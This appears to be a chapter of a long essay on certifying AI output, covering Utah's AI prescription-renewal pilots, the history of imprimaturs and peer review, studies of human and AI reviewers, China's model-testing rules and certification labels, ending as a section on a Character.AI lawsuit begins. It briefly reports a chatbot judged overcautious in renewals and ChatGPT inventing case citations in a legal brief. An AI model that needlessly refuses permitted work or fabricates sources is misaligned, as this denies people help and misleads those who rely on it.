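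Having the doctor decide before seeing the AI's recommendation is an easy way to reduce this bias, but it wouldn't help with missing information. Utah's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If a patient on lisinopril doesn't mention that she is pregnant, and the chatbot doesn't ask, the doctor may see a record that looks complete and approve the renewal. The Oxford trial found that ordinary users often leave out facts like this. To measure how often this happens, a nurse could phone a random sample of patients, take the history again and compare it with the chatbot's version.

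Sampling in phase three would find common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 10% sample covers about 830 a month. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, about eight patients a month are affected, and the sample would include at least one of them in only 57% of months. A 5% sample would do so in 34%. Reviewers would do better to check more of the riskier renewals, such as blood thinners for elderly patients, and fewer of the low-risk ones, such as vitamins.

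### Residents and copies

A human resident who has treated 250 patients without a serious error has not proved an error rate below 1.2% either, yet hospitals let residents work alone. They can do so partly because one resident's faults affect few patients. A resident who doesn't know that swollen lips on lisinopril are a danger sign may harm a few patients before a supervisor, a pharmacist or the next doctor notices, but most other residents will have learned it.

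If a chatbot has the same gap, every copy has it. Suppose one renewal request in 2,000 (an invented figure) comes from a patient who has had this reaction, and the chatbot always renews the drug anyway. There is only a 12% chance that the first 250 requests include such a patient, so the review would probably miss the fault. At 100,000 renewals a year, about 50 patients would then get a drug they should never take again. But once someone finds the fault, the company can correct every copy at once, whereas a hospital would have to retrain its doctors one by one.

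Before any patient uses a machine, its developer can also test it on far more cases than any resident will see. If a doctor needed five minutes to mark each answer, 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, a little over a year of one doctor's full-time work. A company that wants to prescribe for a whole state can afford that. Testers can also include a disproportionate number of rare, dangerous cases. If the chatbot refused lisinopril to all 3,000 test patients with a history of swelling, its true rate of missing that history would probably be no higher than one in 1,000. Combined with the one-in-2,000 figure above, that limit works out to one dangerous renewal in two million.

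These tests check the system's medical judgement, but not what happens when a real patient describes the swelling as "a bit of an allergy" or forgets to mention it. A sensible order would be a very large test on written cases, then a trial with volunteers, and then supervised work with patients, mainly to check the conversations.

Utah seems to have used little of this advantage with Doctronic. The main performance evidence in the company's proposal was its study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants give the state a working version for officials to try to break,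 plus a list of the cases the company used when it tried to break the system itself. That should find obvious faults, but the process doesn't set how many cases must be tested or what error rate is acceptable.

Retuning also undermines a clean record. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that reviewers have found it overcautious. The tuned system would differ from the one whose renewals the doctors checked. Strictly, the count of checked renewals should restart at zero, and a certifier should at least rerun the large written test. Supervisors rarely have this problem with residents, who don't usually become less cautious so suddenly.

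### Bressman's criticism and the state's reply

Eric Bressman, co-author of the 2025 licensing proposal, made the best-argued criticism of the Utah design. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he accepts that refilling stable prescriptions is fairly low-risk and well suited to automation. He objects to the procedure, in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy the system with a promise to study it later. He compares this to American medicine before the Flexner report. He wants national standards for what an AI must be able to do, tests for faults such as invented facts and excessive agreeableness, and a central authority to run them. He thinks the FDA's own guidance makes Doctronic's system a medical device, but he doubts the agency wants the job because it had said nothing publicly about the pilot.

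According to the state's frequently asked questions, a company may propose benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the field have to approve them, with advice from clinicians, and the state publishes the result. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked officials to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal.

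This reply answers only part of the criticism. Bressman never denied that regulators approve the benchmarks, and Doctronic's own proposal, which is attached to the agreement, lists its benchmarks without pass marks. The reply fits Legion and Nolla better, because their pilots have numerical thresholds that a company can fail to meet. It also does not meet his main request, since another state could accept 90% agreement or 100 cases and nobody would have decided which standard was right.

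The reviewing doctors make phase one fairly safe, but because of them it can't show how the system will perform without them. The American College of Physicians wrote of the results that agreement with doctors does not "standing alone" establish that an AI is safe to work independently. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems and whether it treats some groups of patients worse than others. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complained that under such designs human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. That is also true of residency, so it can't be a decisive objection to widening a system's scope in stages, though it has more force when the evidence for each stage is thin.

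Critics also wanted the Doctronic chatbot to see each patient's medical record, as a family doctor would. In its May memorandum the AI office replied that renewals often happen with less information. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve long queues of requests with little individual review. Requiring records would also shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It recommended that the chatbot ask patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they refuse.

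The criticism has changed the pilots. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises an objection made in March by Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, that the state had no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state published results two months later and then began its independent review. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators before approval. Officials' slides for the medical board list a "digital residency" among the long-term models they are considering, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor its supervised practice, and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. This is close to what Bressman proposed, though the slides don't give the number of cases a digital resident would have to complete.

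## Checking a text before it is released

In the first phase of Utah's pilots, a doctor reads every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Bishops' censors and journal referees similarly read manuscripts before publication, and they have done so for long enough that historians and experimenters know a good deal about which faults careful readers catch and what the checking was for.

### The bishop's procedure

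A Catholic author who wants an imprimatur can apply to their own bishop or to the bishop of the place of publication. Canon 830 of the Vatican's Code of Canon Law sets out the procedure, and an instruction of 1992, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *On Some Aspects of the Use of the Instruments of Social Communication*, fills in the details:

1. The bishop picks one or more censors he considers reliable. The country's bishops may keep a list of suitable people or a standing commission, but he can choose someone else.
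2. The censor reads the manuscript and, "laying aside any favoritism", considers only the Church's teaching on faith and morals.
3. The censor gives an opinion in writing. A favourable one is the nihil obstat.
4. After a favourable opinion, the bishop decides whether to give permission. The book must carry his name and the date and place of the permission.
5. If he refuses, he tells the author why.
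6. The author can appeal to the Congregation in Rome or apply to the other bishop. An author who applies to the other bishop has to disclose the first refusal, and the second bishop may not approve the book until he has learned the first one's reasons.

The single criterion keeps the censor's job manageable, because the censor only has to compare the manuscript with published Church teaching. Approval is also narrow. According to the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, it guarantees that the text contains nothing contrary to the Church's authoritative teaching and that everyone has followed canon law. The Church can reverse even this narrow judgement, as it did when it banned a book by Galileo that its own censors had approved.

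The bishop has more freedom than the censor. He may refuse a book that the censor has passed, and he may attach conditions. For example, if a specialised work could confuse readers only in certain places, he can approve it but limit the languages it appears in or how it is published. But anyone who asks for approval has a right to an answer, even where the Church only recommends asking.

The duty to disclose an earlier refusal would be easy to copy for AI. Without it, a company whose chatbot fails a review in one state can try another, and the second regulator may never hear of the failure. A requirement to give written reasons would be harder to copy, because detailed reasons may reveal the test questions, and the company could train its model on them. A certifier could name the kind of fault, such as failing to ask about pregnancy, and keep the test cases secret.

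### From press licensing to refereeing

In England, the Licensing Act of 1662 also required printers to have books approved by a licenser before publication, and a book's subject determined who reviewed it. Law books went to the Lord Chancellor or a senior judge, books on history and politics to a secretary of state, and works of theology, medicine and philosophy to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London.

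The poet John Milton had already made the classic case against such a system in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet addressed to Parliament, which had introduced its own licensing rules the year before. He argued that a fit judge of books would need exceptional learning, but nobody with that learning would want to spend his days reading whatever came in, so he expected the job to go to ignorant or greedy men. He also thought licensing would make books worse, because an author who thought of an improvement during printing would have to go back to the licenser, perhaps several times, or leave it out. Requiring re-approval of every chatbot update would create the same difficulty. Milton did accept that harmful books could be punished after publication, and in 1651 he worked as a licenser himself, for a government newspaper.

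Parliament ignored him, and when it let licensing lapse in 1695 its reasons were mostly practical. The House of Commons complained about delays, fees and the monopoly that the system gave to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The philosopher John Locke, who lobbied against renewal, also objected that one of the Act's grounds for banning a book, that it was "offensive", was so general that it let those in power stop anything they disliked. A censor who works from published doctrine can show an author which sentence conflicts with which teaching, but a licenser who finds a book offensive has no such standard to cite.

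While the Act was in force, the Royal Society of London could license its own books under its 1662 charter from the crown. In 1663 its council resolved that two members must read a book before the Society printed it, and report that it contained only what was "suitable to the design and work of the society". The Paris academy of sciences had a similar rule from 1699, and its members could call themselves academicians on a title page only if the academy had approved the work. Biagioli (2002), in *From Book Censorship to Academic Peer Review*, argues that peer review began in these academies as a branch of state censorship, which the crown delegated because scientific books posed little political risk. Censors and reviewers were often the same people, and in the 1750s about 40% of the royal censors in Paris belonged to one of the major royal academies. In Biagioli's account, the early reviewers,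 like other licensers, checked that a text made no unacceptable claims but did not certify that its claims were good.

Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, found from the Society's archives that even this check was slight. The Society licensed about fifty books between 1665 and 1708, often on the approval of whoever was presiding, and the records show only one refusal. When Robert Hooke would not cut some speculative passages from *Micrographia*, his book of microscope observations, the council let him keep them but made him add a disclaimer on the Society's behalf.

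The Royal Society adopted a more elaborate procedure after an embarrassment in 1751, when the botanist John Hill published a mocking review of weak papers in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal that the Society's secretaries ran privately. He picked out one from 1703 about catching waterfowl by wading up to the neck with a clay pot over one's head. In 1752 the Society took over the journal and set up a committee that voted on papers by secret ballot, officially without discussion and usually after seeing only abstracts. It also began to print a notice, which appeared until 1957, that it would "never" give its opinion "as a body" on any scientific subject and that authors alone answered for their facts and reasoning.

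Written referees' reports became routine at the Royal Society in 1832. The first attempt went badly because the two referees, William Whewell and John Lubbock, could not agree on a joint report (Baldwin, *Peer Review*, 2020). By the 1890s the Society was also asking referees whether papers could be shortened or have fewer pictures, to save money. In Moxham and Fyfe's account, the referees and committees were only intermittently concerned with whether research was reliable. Baldwin traces the expectation that refereeing guarantees sound science to the Cold War, and particularly to 1975, when members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation's grants and scientists defended review by colleagues as indispensable.

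This history disagrees with Biagioli's mainly over how much the licensing privilege mattered. In both accounts, the institution designed the check to protect itself, and readers benefited only where their interests matched the institution's. An AI company's own pre-release review can have the same bias. It is likely to catch answers that would embarrass the company in a newspaper, but may be worse at catching a plausible error about a blood thinner that nobody would trace back to the chatbot.

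### What expert readers miss

Researchers test how well reviewers detect errors by putting errors into papers and counting how many the reviewers report. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors of method and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

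More reviewers help, up to a point. If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, the chance that at least one of them would spot it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 0.64

The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. Training doesn't change much. Schroter and colleagues randomly gave some reviewers a face-to-face course or a self-taught package, and both had only small effects. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. According to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five.

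Reviewers also disagree about which papers deserve publication. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that reviews full papers as journals do, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first test, from 2014. Both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

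Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, and neither set of reviewers knew about the duplicates. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. A paper that one committee accepted had a 50.6% chance of rejection by the other, while a rejected paper had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance. The committees agreed least on which papers to select for special presentation. They picked 29 and 25, and only three were on both lists.

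Cortes and Lawrence later looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Reviewers' scores correlated significantly with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. The reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at ranking the rest. The two chairs estimated that about half of the variation in scores, after adjusting for how severe each reviewer generally was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They warn against treating agreement as the goal, since two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists.

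A referee has to judge whether work is new, important and correct, and only correctness has anything like a fixed answer. A bishop's censor has an easier question to answer, so two censors would presumably agree more often than two conference committees, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### AI as the reviewer

Conferences have begun to use AI to review papers because submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the system wrote a clearly labelled review of all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, 54% of those who answered about the AI reviews found them useful and 20% did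 not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but more likely to exaggerate minor problems. Nearly half of the reviewers and committee members thought the AI had missed something that a human would probably have caught.

Planting errors in papers is a more reliable way to test a reviewing system. Biswas and colleagues put 783 errors into copies of papers from the previous year's conference. Their system, which reviews a paper in several stages and then criticises its own draft, found 64% of them. The same kind of model with one simple prompt found 43%.

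Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies to count false alarms. The choice of model mattered most. When asked to write an ordinary referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small models trained specifically on conference reviews found almost nothing. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems raised in clean copies were false alarms.

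Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by inserting mistakes and others by deleting information. The best of eleven AI systems found 71 of the errors, and all eleven together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. One was the deletion of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant.

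| Study | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Nine major errors in each of three medical papers | 29–33% by an average human reviewer |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 in computer science papers | 64% by the conference's system, 43% with a simple prompt |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 in astrophysics and machine-learning papers | 71% and 81% by the best system in each field |
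| Litvak | 100 in psychology papers | 71% by the best system, 30% by the worst, 93% by all together |

The table makes it hard to argue that human reading is the safer default for errors of this kind. It doesn't prove that AI reviewers are twice as good, because the human figures come from different papers and different errors, and no human reviewer took the newer tests. The table also leaves out the work an editor would have to do to check the points an AI reviewer raises. The best system in Litvak's test raised 512 points about ten papers, and nobody checked whether 441 of them were valid.

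Asking more than one AI reviewer helps if the models differ. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found nothing more, but pooling different models found much more. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence. But two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, which limits the benefit of adding another because agreement between similar advisers adds little.

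Omissions are the main worry in medical answers. If a chatbot renews a lisinopril prescription without asking about pregnancy, a checker has to notice that a question is missing, and AI reviewers are worst at catching this kind of fault.

### The arithmetic of reading

Someone who wanted people to read every AI answer before its release would need

readers = answers per day × minutes per answer ÷ minutes worked per day

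Reading a billion answers a day, at one minute each, would take about 2.1 million people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. If each person worked about 220 days a year, it would take about 3.5 million.

The real number of answers is higher. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports about 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT alone in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second. OpenAI confirmed the figure, and about 330 million of the messages came from the United States, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. At one minute per answer, reading the replies to the American messages would take about 1.1 million people, roughly the number of licensed doctors in the country, and reading the replies to all 2.5 billion would take 8.6 million.

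OpenAI has published no newer figure for daily messages, according to *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a compilation by the marketing company Superlines. But ChatGPT's weekly users passed a billion in August 2026, up from about 700 million a year earlier. If each user still sends as many messages, the total is now around 3.6 billion a day.

Checking only answers on risky subjects would still be a very large task. If one message in twenty were about health, reviewers would have to read 125 million answers a day, which would take more than 400,000 people. The answers would also arrive late, since patients expect a reply within seconds. Milton's complaint that nobody competent would want the job applies even more to reading 480 chatbot answers a day.

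Using AI to check this many answers could be affordable. The cheapest system in Litvak's test cost 0.4 cents per paper, and an answer about lisinopril is much shorter than a paper. At a tenth of that price, checking 2.5 billion answers a day would cost about a million dollars. But that system found only 36 of the 100 errors, so a certifier would still need to know which kinds of error it misses.

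### A professional's signature

Hospitals and law firms already use a more selective form of pre-clearance, in which an AI system drafts a text and a professional approves it before it goes out. The number of drafts then depends on the number of professionals, so there are enough people to review them. But a signature only shows who approved a draft, not how carefully that person read it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors who used AI drafts to answer simulated patient messages. The researchers planted errors in four of the drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without editing it. The percentages are rough because there were so few doctors, but they are in the same range as the results for the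 BMJ reviewers, who knew that their task was to look for faults.

Lawyers have a stronger reason to check what they file, because courts can punish them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed the brief had not looked up any of them. Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings, so the threat of punishment evidently doesn't make every lawyer check.

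A person who promises to read a text may also have an AI read it instead. ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, allowed some reviewers to use language models to understand papers and polish their own prose, and barred others from using them. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned the two policies among a subset of papers and reviewers. The policy made almost no difference to decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under the ban and 26.5% without it. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, such as asking the model to judge the paper. Many blamed their workload, and a busy doctor with forty drafts to check would have the same reason.

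A certifier can measure attention directly by borrowing the researchers' method. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A hospital could slip a few drafts with known errors into each doctor's queue, block them from reaching patients, and record how many the doctor catches. If doctors catch a third of faulty drafts, and one draft in 20 is faulty, about one message in 30 still goes out with an error. The hospital could then decide whether the signature is worth doctors' time, or whether they should read fewer drafts more slowly.

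This check also suits Utah's pilots, where doctors agreed with Doctronic's recommendation 91% of the time. That figure would be more informative if the state also knew how often the same doctors approved deliberately incorrect renewals.

### Testing the source

Since one model version produces many answers, a certifier can test the version before release. In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

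A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets the question counts and pass marks, and a national standard built on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and refresh it regularly. The main tests are:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to questions from the bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
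| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

The company, or a testing firm it hires, does this work and submits the results. Officials then put their own questions to the model, as the *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024).

The scheme's tests are well designed in two ways. The third test stops a company from passing the second by refusing everything. The samples are also large enough to limit the chance of passing by luck. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of such questions has only about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or more on 1,000 of them.

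The test's 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Its questions are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see a lower failure rate, though the test can't show how much lower. It also can't rule out rare failures, which would take tens of thousands of cases without a failure.

The criteria are a larger problem. Seventeen of the 31 risks concern either discrimination or violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity or the image of the state. Only two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content, and these apply to sensitive services such as medical information and counselling. The minimum is 20 questions per risk, so a medical chatbot could pass with only 40 questions on whether its answers are accurate or helpful. Locke's objection to the word "offensive" applies here too, since "the image of the state" means whatever officials currently take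 it to mean. Citizens of a country with a free press would also reject this criterion.

The method doesn't depend on those criteria. A medical regulator could keep the question bank, the minimum samples and the two opposite tests for refusal, but fill the bank with questions on drug interactions. It would still need something like the Oxford trial to find out how the model performs with real patients.

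### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can now check every step of a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which resembles the determinant but has only plus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the table.

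Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps, definitions or axioms by fixed rules. No person has to read the proof, which may run to many thousands of lines, and the check is the same whether a professor or a chatbot wrote it. The kernel comes close to being a perfect censor, because it applies one criterion and gives the same verdict every time.

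People still have to check that the formal statement means what the company announced. In Lean's standard library, a number divided by zero is zero, and 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero). A theorem that uses division or subtraction carelessly may therefore be true only because of these conventions. For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to look at how the formal version defines a method of computation. If the definition allowed methods to use only the constants 0 and 1, for example, the theorem would rule out fewer methods than the famous question covers. The reader should also have Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, because an extra axiom could assume the hard part.

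This leaves experts to read only the statement and its definitions, which may take an afternoon, while the kernel checks the proof. They have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the intended theorem, much as a censor has to decide whether a sentence about the Trinity means the same as the approved formula. Many mathematicians can do this independently, and anyone who disagrees can point to a particular line.

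Little of medicine or law has such a kernel, because no set of axioms implies that a drug lowers blood pressure. Some rules are precise enough for software to enforce, such as Nolla's rule against prescribing for pregnant patients. The software can apply that rule without error once it has the information that a patient is pregnant, but that information has to come from a conversation, which is where the Oxford participants and their chatbots went wrong.

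### Which claims a certifier can clear in advance

A certifier can clear a claim before release if someone has already set a criterion detailed enough that different checkers would usually agree, and if the text contains everything needed to apply that criterion.

| Claim | Criterion | Can a certifier clear it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof | Rules of logic | Yes, once experts have read the statement |
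| A citation or quotation | The source itself | Yes, by looking it up |
| A statement of settled Catholic teaching | Published doctrine | Yes, as bishops do |
| A general fact about a drug | The approved label | Yes, until the label changes |
| A new research finding | Partly fixed | Only for errors of calculation, method and citation |
| A judgement of importance or originality | None that reviewers share | No |
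| Advice to one patient or litigant | Depends on facts outside the text | No |

Citations deserve more attention than they usually get, because the criterion is simple and failures have embarrassed many lawyers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, the one system that always fetched the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Fetching gave no advantage on machine-learning papers, where the models had apparently already learned the literature. Confirming that a case or paper exists is easier than confirming that it supports the claim, and a certifier could require a legal chatbot to check automatically that every source it cites exists.

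For general facts, a certifier could go back to approving texts. A medical board or a drug regulator could approve a few thousand short passages about common drugs, and a chatbot could quote them word for word instead of composing its own. A patient who asked whether lisinopril can cause a cough would get an answer that a pharmacist had checked. A diocese could do the same with passages from an approved catechism. The chatbot could still choose the wrong passage, or one that fit the question but was wrong for the patient because she hadn't mentioned that she was pregnant. The certifier would therefore have to test how the chatbot chooses passages, as it tests any other deployment, but this would be much easier than testing everything a model might write.

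The patient's question about whether to stop the drug belongs in the last row of the table. No approved passage can answer it, because the answer depends on her readings, her other illnesses and why the doctor prescribed the drug. Even if a censor with unlimited time found every sentence of the reply true, the reply could still be the wrong advice for her.

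## Showing readers what has been certified

A chatbot might quote an approved passage about lisinopril and then add its own advice on stopping the drug. The patient needs a way to tell which parts of the reply are certified. Churches and licensing boards have long had a similar problem with books and doctors, and they deal with it by attaching a mark that the public can trace to whoever granted it.

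### Imprimaturs and licence numbers

The Vatican ruled in 1987 that a book may not carry only the words "with ecclesiastical approval", and the 1992 instruction of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith repeats the rule. The publisher must print the name of the bishop who gave permission, with the date and place, where readers will easily notice them. The instruction also recommends naming the canon under which he gave permission.

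These details let a sceptical reader check with the diocese. The date matters because teaching can change. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Church's catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible, so a textbook with an imprimatur from 1995 may correctly report a position the Church no longer holds.

An imprimatur covers only a book's doctrine, though many readers suppose it covers more. A bishop can therefore approve a book that he finds dull or badly argued. American publishers often print a note under the imprimatur explaining that the officials who granted it do not necessarily agree with the contents, presumably because some readers assume they do.

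A doctor's licence number is useful to patients because they can look the doctor up in the state board's online register, which shows whether the licence is current. The Federation of State Medical Boards runs a free search covering the whole country. A register entry is much harder to forge than a certificate on an office wall, because the board keeps the register and the doctor can't edit it.

### What people infer from a label

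Certifiers usually mark only some items, and people draw conclusions about the unmarked ones too. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed this with news headlines. They asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines.

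The warnings worked a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines with a warning scored 0.187, compared with 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. But unmarked headlines scored slightly higher in the group that saw warnings, at 0.229 instead of 0.220 for false ones and 0.542 instead of 0.530 for true ones. The researchers asked some people in the warning group about the unmarked headlines, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

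This can be a perfectly reasonable inference. Let p be the reader's initial confidence that a headline is true and c the share of headlines that fact-checkers have examined. If they never make mistakes and flag every false headline they examine, then

P(true | no warning) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Pennycook and colleagues used a model that allows for mistakes in fact-checking. In a simplified version without mistakes, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a headline is true, and thinks fact-checkers have examined half of all headlines, should be 67% confident in one without a warning. If fact-checkers have actually examined only a tenth, the figure should be 53%. So readers go wrong mainly when they overestimate how much checking goes on.

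The model also implies a remedy, which is to mark true headlines as well as false ones. A second experiment tested this on 1,568 people who share political content online. People in the control group, who saw no warnings, would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture on three-quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the false ones without a stamp. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, so they could tell that an unstamped headline had not been checked. In that group, the effect on unstamped headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed.

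Overall, the warnings in the second group still reduced the sharing of false headlines, from about 30% to 21%. If the effects stayed the same size, warnings would do more harm than good only when they covered less than about a third of false headlines. But the harm would probably shrink as coverage fell, at least among readers who knew how few headlines had been checked.

A missing certificate becomes more informative as more of the good products are certified. Suppose half of all medical chatbots are good enough to pass, and a certifier approves only good ones. When 5% of the good ones have a certificate, a chatbot without one has a 49% chance of being good. When 90% have one, the chance falls to 9%. In the first years of a scheme, patients could learn almost nothing from a missing certificate, and the certifier should say so.

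Labels on AI-generated pictures have similar side effects. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same pattern in two experiments with 11,044 respondents.

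People also read too much into these labels. A label marking a picture as AI-made doesn't indicate whether the claim beside it is true, but in both experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels made people less likely to believe true posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with pictures. Labels helped them reject false claims illustrated with AI images, but made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The evidence on text is more mixed. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, the label lowered perceived accuracy but had little other effect.

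All of these experiments concerned news, and none tested a mark of approval on a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from Scharowski and colleagues (2023), who studied certification labels for AI with 12 interviews and a representative survey of 302 people. Labels increased people's trust in a system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system performs. The survey measured stated trust, so it doesn't show whether labels help people trust the right systems.

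A seal is sometimes a sign that a site is less trustworthy. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites carrying the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites with no seal. TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. The seal of a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, was a somewhat useful sign of trustworthiness.

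A technically sound mark can also mislead. For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The browser displayed it outside the page, so the site could not fake it. But the padlock was no evidence that the site's operator was honest, and criminals who built fake bank pages could get one. Google reported in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its research understood precisely what the padlock meant, and it removed the symbol from Chrome's address bar that year.

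### "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters that other users designed. The governor's office called the suit the "first of its kind" by a governor, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The facts below come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which gives only the state's side.

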